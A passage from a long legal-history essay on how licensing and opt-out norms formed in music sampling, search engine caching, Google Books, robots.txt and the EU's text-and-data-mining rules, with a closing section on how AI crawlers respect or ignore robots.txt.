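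The defendants had argued that other people in the rap business did the same thing, which Duffy dismissed in a footnote as "totally specious". He gave no legal weight to five years of open practice, whereas Sony's lawyers had been able to tell the Supreme Court about millions of households with video recorders. A few dozen producers who had money and whose records could be identified were also much easier to sue than millions of television viewers.

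The defendants' caution counted heavily against them. Duffy called their request for a licence the most persuasive evidence that O'Sullivan's copyrights were valid, reasoning that nobody would offer to pay for an invalid one. He also took Warner's clearance department as proof that the company knew it needed permission.

Duffy's ruling, as a trial judge's, bound no other court, but the industry treated it as settled law. Biz Markie called his next album *All Samples Cleared*, a title the law firm CLL reused for its retrospective. By 1994, "every second of sound had to be cleared", Chuck D told McLeod and DiCola, and Public Enemy could no longer make the kind of record it had made six years earlier.

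### Four appeals that left the law open

Judges after Duffy were more careful, and several were more sympathetic to samplers. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the Supreme Court considered 2 Live Crew's rap version of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman". The group had offered to pay for a licence, but the publisher had refused. An appeals court had presumed that a commercial use was unfair. The justices unanimously rejected this presumption and held that a commercial parody could be fair use, because a parody has to copy part of its target to comment on it.

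The Court also undercut Duffy's inference from the licence request. It wrote that 2 Live Crew might have asked for a licence to avoid a lawsuit, and that fair use needs no permission. But it sent the case back for evidence on whether the song harmed the market for ordinary rap versions of the original. The parties settled, and the publisher licensed the parody. *Campbell* gave samplers some hope but little protection, because the dispute concerned only the composition and most samplers do not parody the records they use.

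*Newton v. Diamond* depended on the difference between the copyright in a recording and the copyright in the composition. The Beastie Boys had looped six seconds of a piece by the jazz flautist James Newton in "Pass the Mic" (1992). They licensed the recording from his label for $1,000 but never asked Newton, who had kept the rights to the composition. They used three notes of the composition over a held fourth note. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in California, held in its final 2004 opinion that this use was *de minimis*, too trivial to infringe, because an average listener would not recognise Newton's composition in it.

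The Sixth Circuit, which covers Tennessee and three states to its north, refused to apply that test to recordings in *Bridgeport Music v. Dimension Films* (2005). The case concerned a two-second guitar chord from a Funkadelic record, which the rap group N.W.A. had lowered in pitch and looped in a track that appeared in a film. The trial judge thought no reasonable listener would notice the source. The appeals judges wrote "Get a license or do not sample" and thought it didn't matter whether listeners would notice.

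The judges based this on a sentence in the Copyright Act that gives the owner of a recording the right to make new works that rearrange or remix its actual sounds. They inferred that nobody else may use any of those sounds, however few. They also argued that a clear rule would spare courts and companies from arguing over each fragment, and that nobody samples by accident. A producer who found the price too high could hire musicians to play the part again, they reasoned, and this would limit licence fees. They noted that many artists and labels already sought licences routinely. They left fair use for the trial court to decide.

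Eleven years later the Ninth Circuit read the same sentence the opposite way. In *VMG Salsoul v. Ciccone* (2016), the owner of a disco recording sued Madonna over a 0.23-second burst of horns in "Vogue". Two of the three judges held that Congress had written the sentence to limit recording owners' rights by allowing others to imitate their recordings, and had not meant to abolish the rule that trivial copying is lawful. They acknowledged that their ruling created a conflict between the circuits, which the Supreme Court has not resolved.

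### Why the labels kept buying licences

After *VMG Salsoul*, a label in Los Angeles could in theory stop clearing very short samples, but it also sells its records in Nashville, where *Bridgeport* is still binding and the owner of a sampled recording can sue. The label would then face statutory damages, and an injunction could stop sales of the album in the week of its release.

The labels would probably have been cautious even under a milder law, because they owned recordings that other people wanted to sample. A ruling that let Warner's artists sample without a licence would also have let others sample Warner's recordings. Once hip-hop was selling in the millions, old soul and funk catalogues became a source of income, and a label that argued for free sampling would have weakened its own claim to that income.

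The large labels also dealt with each other constantly. A label that paid a rival for a drum loop one month might collect from it the next, so neither had much to gain from a fight. The litigation fits this explanation. A songwriter's own company brought *Grand Upright*, and publishers brought *Campbell* and, with a small independent label, *Bridgeport*. Newton, a jazz musician, and VMG Salsoul, which owned an old disco catalogue, also sued. None of these owners released many sample-based records, so a strict rule would have cost them little. In 2001 Bridgeport Music, the most aggressive of them, joined related companies in suing some 800 defendants in one complaint, which the trial court split into 476 cases.

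Clearing samples cost labels little, because their contracts put most of the expense on the artist. Recording artists commonly promise that their work infringes nobody's rights and agree to reimburse the label if it does, and clearance fees usually come out of their royalties. In *Grand Upright*, Markie's lawyers complained in a letter that Cold Chillin' had released the album before getting all the permissions, perhaps expecting to "look to Biz" if anyone objected. Before 1991, the promise to reimburse made it easier for labels to risk using uncleared samples. Once courts were threatening injunctions, which no artist could reimburse, the same contracts made it easy for labels to insist on a licence for every sample.

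### Doctrinal feedback

In *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law* (2007), James Gibson describes a loop he calls doctrinal feedback, which needs no lobbying or planning. Few copyright lawyers would dispute his premises that fair use is hard to predict and losing is very expensive. Films and records also pass through insurers, distributors and broadcasters, who can insist on paperwork. So people buy licences even when they would probably win in court. Those purchases then weigh against the next user under the fourth fair use factor.

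Gibson (2020), in *Rights Accretion Redux*, gives the example of a user who in Year One has an 80 per cent chance of winning on fair use but buys a licence to avoid the other 20 per cent. Others do the same, and by Year Three licences for that use are actively traded. In Year Four a user who goes to court has only about a 20 per cent chance of winning, because the owner can now point to lost fees. Uses that had been entirely safe have meanwhile become slightly doubtful because they are similar to one that now requires a licence, and the process starts again with them.

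*American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994) is the best-known example of a court counting lost licence fees as market harm. The parties agreed to focus on one scientist at the oil company Texaco, who had photocopied eight articles from a chemistry journal for his files. The publishers could not show that they had lost many subscriptions, so their claim rested mainly on lost licence fees. Any unlicensed use could be said to lose the owner a fee, so the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, counted only fees from markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". By 1994 a market for photocopying licences met that description, and Texaco lost by two votes to one. The same reasoning now arises in disputes over licences for AI training data.

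Sampling fits the early steps of Gibson's account very well. The law was unclear, the penalties were severe, and the industry made a habit of buying permission. The last step is harder to find. Duffy used the defendants' request for a licence to establish who owned the song and what the defendants knew, and he never reached fair use. The *Bridgeport* judges mentioned the licensing trade, which plainly reassured them that their rule was workable. But they were interpreting a sentence in the statute and expressly left fair use undecided, so the fourth factor played no part. In *VMG Salsoul*, the judges ruled for the sampler even though clearance had been routine for a quarter of a century.

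In the sampling case that comes closest to showing Gibson's mechanism, the lack of a licensing market helped the user. The rapper Drake opened "Pound Cake" (2013) with about 35 seconds of speech from an old record by the jazz organist Jimmy Smith. Drake's side had licensed the recording but not the composition. The Second Circuit held in 2020 that the use was fair, partly because Smith's estate had never tried to develop a market for licensing the piece. An owner who had sold such licences would presumably have had a better case, as Gibson would predict.

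Court rulings frightened people into licensing samples, but licensing became the norm mainly through contracts and company policy. The courts have not held that the existence of a licensing market makes a licence compulsory, so the effect is weaker than doctrinal feedback. For a producer without a lawyer the result is much the same, because no distributor will take a record with unlicensed samples.

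Gibson now thinks he put too much weight on risk aversion in his original argument. Other scholars had pointed out that creative people may be more willing than most to take risks. He replied that his loop does not depend on users being risk-averse, because legal fees, injunctions and statutory damages can make a licence the better choice even for someone indifferent to risk.

Gibson was happier to admit his other mistake, which was thinking in 2007 that users could never agree among themselves to stop buying unnecessary licences. Documentary film-makers had already written a joint statement in 2005 on what they considered fair use, and they persuaded their insurers to accept it. Teachers, librarians, journalists and others followed with codes of their own. Record producers are not among the groups he lists. The obvious reason is that the companies that would have to sign a sampling code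 sell clips as well as buy them, while documentary makers mostly buy them.

Asay (2019) raises a broader objection in *Risk Taking and Rights Balancing in Intellectual Property Law*. He argues that start-ups often go ahead without a licence because they exist to pursue untested markets. Established companies sometimes do the same when the potential reward is large enough, though he considers start-ups the more dependable risk-takers. When rights owners sue, courts can decide directly whether a licence is needed, which can offset the effect of others' caution.

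Small and new companies took the risks in American sampling in the 1980s, but they paid when copyright owners pursued them. The important wins for users came from 2 Live Crew, the Beastie Boys, Madonna and Drake, who were successful enough to afford an appeal. A defendant who fights can also lose, as in *Bridgeport*, and leave everyone else with a stricter rule. Asay's counterweight therefore exists, but it depends on a defendant with the money and the will to spend years in court.

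### Twenty-seven years over two seconds

In 1997 the German producer Moses Pelham and a co-writer took about two seconds of percussion from "Metall auf Metall", a 1977 track by the electronic group Kraftwerk, and looped it under "Nur mir", a song by the rapper Sabrina Setlur. Kraftwerk's founders sued. In *Metall auf Metall*, Klassen-Rock (2026) dates the dispute to 1999 and counts five rounds in Germany's Federal Court of Justice alone.

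| Year | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Hamburg Regional Court | For Kraftwerk |
| 2008 | Federal Court of Justice | Even a tiny fragment can infringe, but an exception for free adaptation might apply |
| 2012 | Federal Court of Justice | For Kraftwerk, because a producer could have recreated the sound |
| 2016 | Federal Constitutional Court | For Pelham: the earlier rulings gave too little weight to artistic freedom |
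| 2019 | EU Court of Justice | Sampling needs permission unless the fragment is unrecognisable to the ear |
| 2022 | Hamburg Higher Regional Court | Lawful as pastiche since June 2021 |
| April 2026 | EU Court of Justice | Defines pastiche |
| September 2026 | Federal Court of Justice | For Pelham, upholding the 2022 ruling |

In 2012 the German judges reasoned, much as the *Bridgeport* judges had, that a producer who can replay a part has no need to copy it. The Constitutional Court disagreed. It held that replaying a sound is no substitute in a genre that works with the original recordings, and that being able to ask for a licence does not protect artistic freedom, because the owner can refuse or set any price. In *Texaco*, by contrast, the availability of a licence had counted against the user.

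The case then depended on an exception for caricature, parody and pastiche that Germany introduced on 7 June 2021 and EU law had long allowed. The meaning of "pastiche" was unclear. The EU court's press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for 'pastiche'* (2026), describes it as a work that evokes an existing one, differs noticeably from it, and uses some of its characteristic elements to engage with it in a recognisable artistic or creative dialogue. That dialogue can be a tribute, an open imitation of style, or humour or criticism. It need only be recognisable to someone who knows the original, whatever the sampler intended.

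On 3 September 2026 the Federal Court of Justice applied this definition and ruled for Pelham. According to the court's headnotes, reproduced in *Volltext BGH liegt vor* (Beckmann, 2026), an owner who loses on copyright can't normally bring the same complaint under unfair competition law.

European producers do not infringe the recording right if they alter a sample beyond recognition, and they may qualify for the pastiche exception if they make the borrowing obvious and do something new with it. They still need a licence to use a recognisable loop just because it sounds good. The court found that Setlur's song engaged artistically with Kraftwerk's rhythm from within a different genre. The German music industry association objects that if this is enough, nobody can tell which commercial samples still require payment, and it fears for the established licensing market (Schwarzkopp, 2026, *BGH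 entscheidet pro Moses Pelham im Rechtsstreit mit Kraftwerk*).

Pelham's victory is also partial. Ralf Hütter, Kraftwerk's surviving founder, points out that the courts ruled in the group's favour for the years 2002 to 2021 and that Pelham still owes damages. Few producers would take that risk, and those who read about the case in 2010 or 2020 had good reason to buy a licence or leave the sample out.

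### What the licences cost

Once clearance was compulsory in practice, owners raised their prices. According to McPherson LLP, publishers now generally take 15 to 50 per cent of the new song. The owner of the recording typically gets an advance of $5,000 to $10,000, plus 2 to 7 cents for each copy sold. These terms are workable for a song with one sample, but if a song used seven, the publishers would own 105 per cent of it even at the lowest rate.

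*Bridgeport*'s argument that replaying a riff would hold prices down applies only to the recording licence. A producer who hires a guitarist to replay the riff still copies the composition, so replaying doesn't limit what the publisher can charge. McLeod points out in Techdirt's *How Copyright Law Makes Sample-Based Music Impossibly Expensive* that costs also multiply when the sampled song itself contains samples, because the owners of those samples must agree too.

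McLeod and DiCola estimated what two sample-heavy albums from the golden age of sampling would have cost at later licence rates. Willey (2014), a submission to the U.S. Copyright Office, gives their results as a loss of $4.47 per copy on Public Enemy's *Fear of a Black Planet* (1990) and $7.87 per copy on the Beastie Boys' *Paul's Boutique* (1989). At sales of 1.5 million and 2.5 million copies, the losses total about $6.7 million and $19.7 million. Boing Boing's *Creative License* (2011), a review of their book, reports $6.8 million and $19.8 million, probably because of rounding.

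The figures are plausible. McLeod and DiCola estimate that *Paul's Boutique* contains between 100 and 300 samples. At 2 to 7 cents each, 100 samples would cost $2 to $7 a copy for the recordings alone. Nobody would have released such an album at the estimated loss of $7.87 a copy. The Beastie Boys would have used fewer samples or negotiated, and some owners would have accepted less than the standard rate. The estimate shows that this particular record became impossible to sell at a profit, but it does not measure how much worse off music was as a result.

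It is also better evidence about prices than about the need for permission. Boing Boing describes *Paul's Boutique* as uncleared, but its engineer, Mario Caldato, has recalled spending about $250,000 on sample licences. Over 2.5 million copies, that is 10 cents a copy, and the later estimate is nearly 80 times as high. A collage of samples could be licensed in the early market, when owners charged flat fees of $500 to $1,000, but not in the later one, when each owner wanted a share of the song.

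Old licences also caused problems. De La Soul had paid for many of its samples, but its early albums did not reach the streaming services until March 2023, largely because clearances written for vinyl and cassettes did not cover downloads and streams. The albums were missing for more than a decade from the main way people listened to music.

The evidence suggests that sampling usually helps the songs it borrows from. The law professor Mike Schuster studied *All Day*, a free album that the producer Girl Talk assembled from hundreds of uncleared samples in 2010. In a 2015 article he reported that the sampled songs sold better in the year after the album's release than in the year before, at a confidence level of 92.5 per cent, a little short of the usual 95. His larger 2019 study with David Mitchell and Kenneth Brown also found that sales rose after sampling. Neither study could assign samples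 at random, and producers may pick songs that are already coming back into fashion. Still, if sampling seldom takes sales away from the original, the main harm an owner can claim is the lost licence fee, and that claim is open to Samuelson's objection that it is circular.

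## Search engines: caching, robots.txt and the opt-out rule

In the 1990s, while record labels were making permission the default for samples, search engines copied every web page they could find unless its owner had told them not to in an agreed way. Under this opt-out rule, they treated owners who did nothing as willing. By 2006, when a judge first ruled on Google's stored copies, the company had indexed billions of pages and had asked almost none of their owners for permission.

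### Copying the web, and how to refuse

A search engine sends out a program called a crawler, which requests a web page as a browser does and follows the links on it to find more. The site's server replies with a copy of the page, which the search engine stores. Other software records which words appear in the stored copy, so that the engine can answer a query without searching the web again. The results page reproduces a line or two of the text, known as a snippet. Until 2024, many Google results also had a link labelled "Cached", which opened Google's latest stored copy of the page instead of the live one.

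Crawling a page makes a copy of it, indexing uses that copy and reproduces part of it, and caching delivers a whole copy to anyone who asks. Each step involves the copyright owner's exclusive right of reproduction.

The means of refusing came from the people who wrote the crawlers. In 1993 and 1994 some crawlers had swamped servers with requests or blundered into the wrong places, such as scripts that recorded votes. Martijn Koster, who worked at the British software company Nexor, proposed that site operators put a text file named robots.txt at the top level of their sites, for crawlers to read first. Two lines shut every crawler out of a whole site:

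```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /
```

The asterisk on the first line stands for all crawlers, and the slash on the second for every page.

Members of a mailing list for crawler authors agreed on the robots.txt format on 30 June 1994. The text they agreed on, the Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994), describes the format as a common facility that most crawler authors offered to site owners and that is "not enforced by anybody". The text is about protecting servers and does not mention copyright. Three days after the agreement, Koster (1994) announced in *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* that most crawlers in operation already used the file or would soon.

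Search engines later added finer controls, which go in the code of an individual page. The second line here lets an engine list the page but not offer a cached copy of it:

```
<TITLE>An example page</TITLE>
<META NAME="ROBOTS" CONTENT="NOARCHIVE">
```

### Field v. Google

Blake Field, a lawyer and author in Nevada, knew about the no-archive tag and set out to have his work cached. Over three days in January 2004 he created 51 works, and he registered the copyright in each one separately. He put them all on a new website, free to read, with a robots.txt file that allowed all crawlers, and left the no-archive tag off his pages. Google's crawler visited the site, "Cached" links appeared beside his pages, and he sued Google in April.

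Field claimed no actual loss. He asked for statutory damages of $50,000 a work, or $2.55 million. He had registered the works separately, which suited a claim counted by the work, but to win that much for each he would have had to prove wilful infringement. The trial judge, Jones (2006), in *Blake A. Field VS Google, Inc*, found that Field had "decided to manufacture a claim" in the hope of making money from a standard practice. Google took the links down as soon as it learned of the suit, before Field had served the papers.

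The judge ruled for Google on five grounds, any one of which would have defeated the claim for damages.

| Ground | Reasoning | Did Field's own knowledge matter? |
|---|---|---|
| No direct infringement | The user who clicks the link makes the copy, and Google's computers only respond | No |
| Implied licence | Field knew that Google would read silence as permission, and stayed silent | Yes |
| Estoppel | Field let Google rely on his silence and hid his objection | Yes |
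| Fair use | Cached copies serve new purposes and harm no market | Only as a supporting point |
| Caching safe harbor | Google kept pages for 14 to 20 days, which is temporary storage | No |

The industry's convention mattered most to the second ground, implied licence. An owner's silence can amount to a licence if the owner knows of a use and encourages it. Google's expert, John Levine, testified that the no-archive tag was a well-known standard and that site owners typically used such tags to tell search engines what they allowed. Field did not dispute this, and he admitted knowing about the tag. Under the convention, omitting the tag signalled permission, and Field's admission showed that he understood this when he left it out. Jones held that Field's conduct was "reasonably interpreted as the grant of a license".

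Without the admission, the argument has a gap, because someone who has never heard of the tag has not chosen to leave it out. Many people with web pages in 2004 must have been in that position.

The judge relied on the convention again in his fair use analysis, which did not require an admission. He wrote that site owners could disable "Cached" links in seconds, yet the owners of billions of pages, including Disney and ESPN, chose to leave them on. He took this as evidence that owners did not regard the cached copy as a substitute for their own page and would not demand payment for it. He also treated Google's practice of obeying the tags as evidence of good faith, which he weighed as an additional factor. Inferring owners' views from their leaving the links on is reasonable for Disney, which had people to run its websites, but for everyone else it treats doing nothing as a decision.

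Field also argued that Google had deprived him of a licence fee. In a footnote the judge replied that on this reasoning every fair use would harm the market. He found no evidence that a market for caching licences existed or was likely to develop. This was the reverse of Gibson's doctrinal feedback, because search engines had never paid and so there was no licensing market for a court to count against them.

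Fifteen years earlier, in *Grand Upright*, Judge Duffy gave no weight to the rap industry's custom. The defendants there could show only that other producers copied too, whereas Google could show how copyright owners behaved when they had an easy way to refuse.

*Field* is a trial judge's ruling, so it binds no other court. Because Field knew about the tag and deliberately set up his claim, the ruling is also a weak guide to how judges would treat an ordinary author who had never heard of the tag. Field challenged only the copies that reached users through Cached links, not those Google's crawler made when it first collected his pages, so the order did not decide whether crawling itself is lawful.

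### How far other courts followed

Gordon Roy Parker, a writer who represented himself, sued Google in Pennsylvania over its archive of online discussion groups. The judge dismissed the case in March 2006, citing *Field* on automatic copying. Two years later, in Parker's suit against Yahoo and Microsoft over their caches, the judge inferred a licence from his failure to opt out or complain. The judge still let him pursue a claim over copies the companies kept showing after he sued, which implies that such a licence lasts only until the owner objects.

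The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, protected search engines without relying on consent. In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003), an image search engine had copied a photographer's pictures and displayed them as thumbnails. The court found this fair because the thumbnails helped people find information, while the originals served an artistic purpose. Arriba had to copy each image whole so that users could recognise it. The court extended this protection in *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007). Perfect 10 sold nude photographs through a members-only website, and Google had found copies on other sites that had posted them without permission. A robots.txt file on Perfect 10's own site could not have kept those copies out of Google's results. The court still held that the thumbnails were probably fair use, even though Perfect 10 was selling small versions of its pictures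 for mobile phones.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice reached a similar result in 2010. An artist had sued Google over thumbnails of pictures on her website. The court held that she had consented to them by opening the site to search engines and not using the available means to keep them out.

Belgian courts rejected this reasoning. Copiepresse, which manages rights for the country's French- and German-language newspapers, sued Google in 2006 over the headlines and extracts on Google News and the cached copies of articles that the papers charged for. Google pointed out that the papers could have used robots.txt or the no-archive tag. A Brussels court ruled for the papers in 2007, and an appeal court agreed in 2011. The courts reasoned that copyright requires permission in advance and that failing to block a crawler is not permission.

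Google responded in July 2011 by dropping the newspapers from its main search results as well. The papers protested, and within days Copiepresse had agreed to their return. In the 2012 settlement, Google agreed to buy advertising in the papers but paid nothing for their content. The newspapers had won in court but found that they could not do without the traffic. This is also a reason to be careful with the argument from silence in *Field*. A site that opts out of search loses visitors, so an owner's silence may reflect a fear of losing them more than any approval of the copying.

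In the United States, the news agency Associated Press won a similar argument against Meltwater, which sold subscribers reports on news stories that matched their keywords. For each story, the report included its opening and a sentence around the keyword. Meltwater argued that the AP had given it an implied licence because the websites carrying AP stories did not exclude its crawler. In *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), Judge Denise Cote held that a site which admits crawlers in order to appear in search results does not license a crawler's owner to use the material in other ways, since the opposite rule would leave copyright owners to prevent infringement themselves. The AP could not easily have opted out, because Meltwater took many of the stories from the sites of the AP's customers, who wrote their own robots.txt files.

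Cote rejected fair use too. Meltwater's subscribers clicked through to the original for only 0.08 per cent of the excerpts, so the service was replacing the stories instead of leading readers to them. The AP, unlike Field, also had a licensing market, since it was already selling licences to Meltwater's competitors.

### Google Books: the opt-out rule beyond the web

In December 2004 Google announced that it would scan the collections of several large libraries, including those of Michigan, Harvard and Oxford, and make the text searchable. Unlike people who put up web pages, authors whose books were in these libraries had not chosen to put their work where crawlers could reach it.

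In August 2005, after complaints from publishers, Google paused its scanning of books in copyright so that owners could send in lists of titles to leave out. The publishers' trade association replied that the law required Google to ask permission, rather than requiring owners to object. The Authors Guild sued in September, and five large publishers followed in October. Google resumed scanning in November. The pause was an act of self-restraint, but it lasted less than three months and was an attempt to apply the web's opt-out rule to books, which copyright owners refused to accept.

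The parties then tried to write the opt-out rule into a settlement. Under a deal announced in 2008 and revised in 2009, Google would have paid $125 million and gained the right to sell access to complete out-of-print books unless their owners objected. As a class action settlement, it would have bound almost every copyright owner within its scope who did not opt out.

Judge Denny Chin rejected the Google Books settlement in March 2011. The lawsuit was about scanning and snippets, but the settlement would have licensed the sale of entire books, which Google had never claimed was fair use. Chin found it incongruous with the purpose of copyright to put the burden of opting out on owners when Google had copied their works without asking. Many owners could not be found, so they were unlikely to opt out. Google would have had a monopoly over their books, because nobody else could have obtained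 a licence from them. Chin thought Congress should decide what to do about such works. He also said many objections would disappear if the settlement covered only owners who opted in, but the parties never agreed to that.

After the settlement failed, the case returned to the question of fair use. Chin ruled for Google in 2013, and the Second Circuit affirmed in October 2015. By then Google had scanned more than 20 million books. The appeal judges asked whether the search tool served a different purpose from the books and whether it replaced them. They stressed how little a reader could see. A snippet was about an eighth of a page, a search showed at most three from any book, and Google permanently withheld one page in ten. Google also let owners remove a book from snippet view, but the judges' reasoning did not depend on that.

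The opt-out rule failed in its most ambitious form, but courts allowed the copying on other grounds. Google kept the search engine it had built before the law was settled, but did not gain the right to sell books under that rule.

### Europe writes the opt-out into law

The European Union adopted an opt-out rule by statute in 2019. Article 4 of its copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis that looks for patterns), unless the owner has expressly reserved that right. Owners of online material can do this by "machine-readable means". Article 3 gives research organisations and cultural institutions a separate exception with no opt-out. Article 4 covers only copying for analysis, so it did not overturn the Belgian judgments, which concerned republication.

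Meanwhile robots.txt was becoming an official standard. In July 2019 Google, working with Koster, submitted a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that sets the internet's technical standards. *Explaining robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about half a billion websites relied on the file by then. The IETF published the standard, written by Koster and three Google employees, in September 2022. A June 2022 draft by Koster and colleagues described rules that crawlers were "expected to obey". The final text, *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022), softened this to "requested to honor" and kept a sentence saying that the rules are not a form of access authorization.

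Article 53 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 then required providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and respecting the opt-outs that owners make under the directive, as CEPIC's *European Commission launches stakeholder consultation on AI Act opt-out protocols* explains. A voluntary code of practice shows how providers can comply. In March 2025 the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) named robots.txt and cited the IETF standard by number. Project DISCO, which is run by a technology trade association, confirms that signatories of the final code commit to following the file. Robots.txt, which a mailing list agreed on in 1994 and nobody enforced, thus became a recognised way of meeting a legal obligation. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only its safety chapter, but the Act's duty still applies to both.

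The directive left open what counts as machine-readable. In Hamburg, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that compiles image datasets for AI, for downloading one of his pictures from a stock agency whose terms of use prohibited automated copying. The appeal court ruled for LAION in December 2025. According to the law firm Garrigues, the court required a reservation of rights that automated systems can find, interpret and apply reliably, and the case went on to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. An ordinary sentence in a website's terms may not meet the appeal court's test.

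Robots.txt does meet that requirement, but only the site's operator controls it. The 1994 text already noted that a server's administrator could maintain the file, but the people who wrote individual documents could not. A photographer whose work appears on an agency's site, or on a stranger's, cannot edit that site's file. Several other systems, including TDMRep, TDM·AI, C2PA and IPTC PLUS, attach the reservation to the work itself or use a different file. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* lists these four as evidence of a fragmented field. The European Commission consulted on these systems until January 2026. According to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*, it plans to publish a list of generally agreed methods and review it at least every two years.

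### Whether American law makes crawlers obey

No American statute mentions robots.txt, so publishers have tried to bring it under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which prohibits circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work.

Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET, Mashable and IGN, sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, had copied its articles despite robots.txt instructions not to. Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, assumed this was true, as a judge must at that stage, but dismissed the section 1201 claim for two reasons. First, a robots.txt file, like a "keep off the grass" sign, does not control access, because a crawler needs no password or special process to get past it. Second, disregarding a request is not circumvention, which means disabling or breaking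 something.

Ziff Davis cited a 2007 case in which a court had treated robots.txt as an access control. In that case, the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine was set up to withhold archived pages that a site's robots.txt excluded, so the file did stop people from seeing them. Ziff Davis then asked to add allegations about industry practice and OpenAI's own understanding of the file, and Stein refused. Industry practice could not make an owner's refusal count as an access control, although in *Field* it had made an owner's silence count as permission.

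The case continued on Ziff Davis's main claim, that OpenAI infringed its copyrights by copying the articles. *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the ruling deals only with section 1201 and so leaves the most important questions open. A site owner might still argue that ignoring the file breaches a contract or interferes with a server. A refusal in robots.txt should also defeat any claim of implied licence, and a judge who followed *Field* in weighing good faith could count the refusal against the crawler's owner.

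Sites that use technical barriers to block crawlers have done better. Google protects its results pages with SearchGuard, a system that tests whether a visitor is a person or a program. Reddit, which licenses its content to Google, sued SerpApi, which sells a tool for getting past SearchGuard, and Perplexity, an AI search company that allegedly used the tool. In 2026 a judge let most of the section 1201 claims proceed. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the judge rejected the argument that a measure cannot control access if human visitors can see the same material, and compared SearchGuard to a door that uses facial recognition to admit only residents.

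Google, the company that benefited most from the opt-out rule, sued SerpApi to stop it from copying without permission. According to Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*, a California judge dismissed the suit in July 2026, at least for now, because Google had not plausibly alleged that SearchGuard operated with the authority of the copyright owners whose work appeared in Google's search results. Stan (2026), in *Court tosses Google's DMCA suit against scraper SerpApi*, notes that trying again could draw attention to Google's own scraping.

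### What AI crawlers do

For nearly three decades the large search engines mostly obeyed robots.txt, though no law required it. They had reason to, since they sent visitors to the sites they copied, and owners who felt badly treated could withdraw their pages. A company that collects text to train a model offers site owners much less in return, and removing a page later does not remove it from a model already trained on it.

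OpenAI published the name of its crawler, GPTBot, in August 2023, which let sites block it specifically, and Google introduced a separate setting for AI training the following month. These were opt-outs like those for search engines, but they arrived after both companies had trained large models on web text. Rijo reports that the share of the world's 1,000 largest websites blocking GPTBot rose from 5 per cent at its launch to 35.7 per cent by August 2024. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data, examined 14,000 web domains and estimated that site owners used robots.txt to put about 5 per cent of the text in three major training collections off limits in the year to April 2024. For text from the most important sources, the figure was more than 25 per cent.

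Those sites had been treated as willing because they had not objected. Once AI companies gave them a reason to refuse and a crawler name to list in robots.txt, many refused. This suggests that their earlier silence was consent to search and to little else.

Evidence on whether the crawlers comply is mixed. In 2025, researchers at Duke University varied the robots.txt rules on their institution's websites and found that bots obeyed strict rules less often than mild ones and that AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. Rijo reports that 15 per cent of AI fetchers in Europe ignored the file. In August 2025 the network company Cloudflare set up new websites that banned all crawlers, asked Perplexity about them and received detailed answers. Cloudflare concluded that Perplexity was disguising its crawler as an ordinary browser. When it ran the same test on ChatGPT, OpenAI's fetcher read the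 file and stopped.

Perplexity disputed the finding and argued that an assistant fetching a page for one user is doing what a browser does, so rules for crawlers should not apply. The argument has some merit, because the 1994 convention was meant for programs that roam the web by themselves. Cloudflare also has an interest in the finding, because it sells protection against bots. Still, all these counts include only bots that observers could identify, so they are more likely to understate the problem than to exaggerate it.

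Site owners have turned to measures stronger than robots.txt. In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on new websites that use its network, so AI companies now need permission before crawling them. Under the *Reddit* ruling, such barriers are more likely than a robots.txt file to receive legal protection.

### New signals for AI

Robots.txt tells a crawler which pages it may collect but not what the crawler's owner may do with them. In January 2025 the IETF set up a working group to develop a way for publishers to state preferences about AI. *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026) proposes adding a new kind of line to the file. The line "Content-Usage: train-ai=n" would ask the crawler's owner not to train AI on a page, while still letting the crawler collect it for other purposes. If a publisher changed its preference, the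 change would apply only when the crawler next fetched the page, and not to copies already collected.

The group expected to finish in September 2025, but its final call for comments brought fundamental objections. IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) explains that AI is a technique, not a purpose, and that search engines use it throughout their systems, so a publisher who refused "AI" might also be refusing search. The editors started again with categories based on purpose, and by December 2025 they had reduced these to two, search and the training of foundation models. A result counts as search only if it links to the source and quotes it word for word, so an AI-written summary would not qualify. This distinction is close to the one American courts had drawn between Google's thumbnails and Meltwater's reports.

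The proposed standard has no more force than the old one. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2025) states that preferences create no rights or prohibitions by themselves, and that recipients may choose to respect them. It lists reasons for overriding a preference, such as accessibility, research and preservation. In Europe, though, a clear signal could have legal effect as a reservation under the directive, so publishers and AI companies have a strong interest in the standard's wording. In June 2026, Tori Noble accused some companies on Techdirt of trying to write their business models into the IETF's standards, and warned that restrictions on AI crawlers would also hurt journalists, researchers and archives.

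The IETF AI Preferences Working Group responded to the disagreement by cutting its drafts to a minimum. It had reset its deadline to August 2026, and that month Keller and Thomson (2026) published another version of *AI Preference Vocabulary* with a notice that its contents did not reflect the group's consensus.

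## File sharing, Aereo and YouTube: when fast growth failed and when it held

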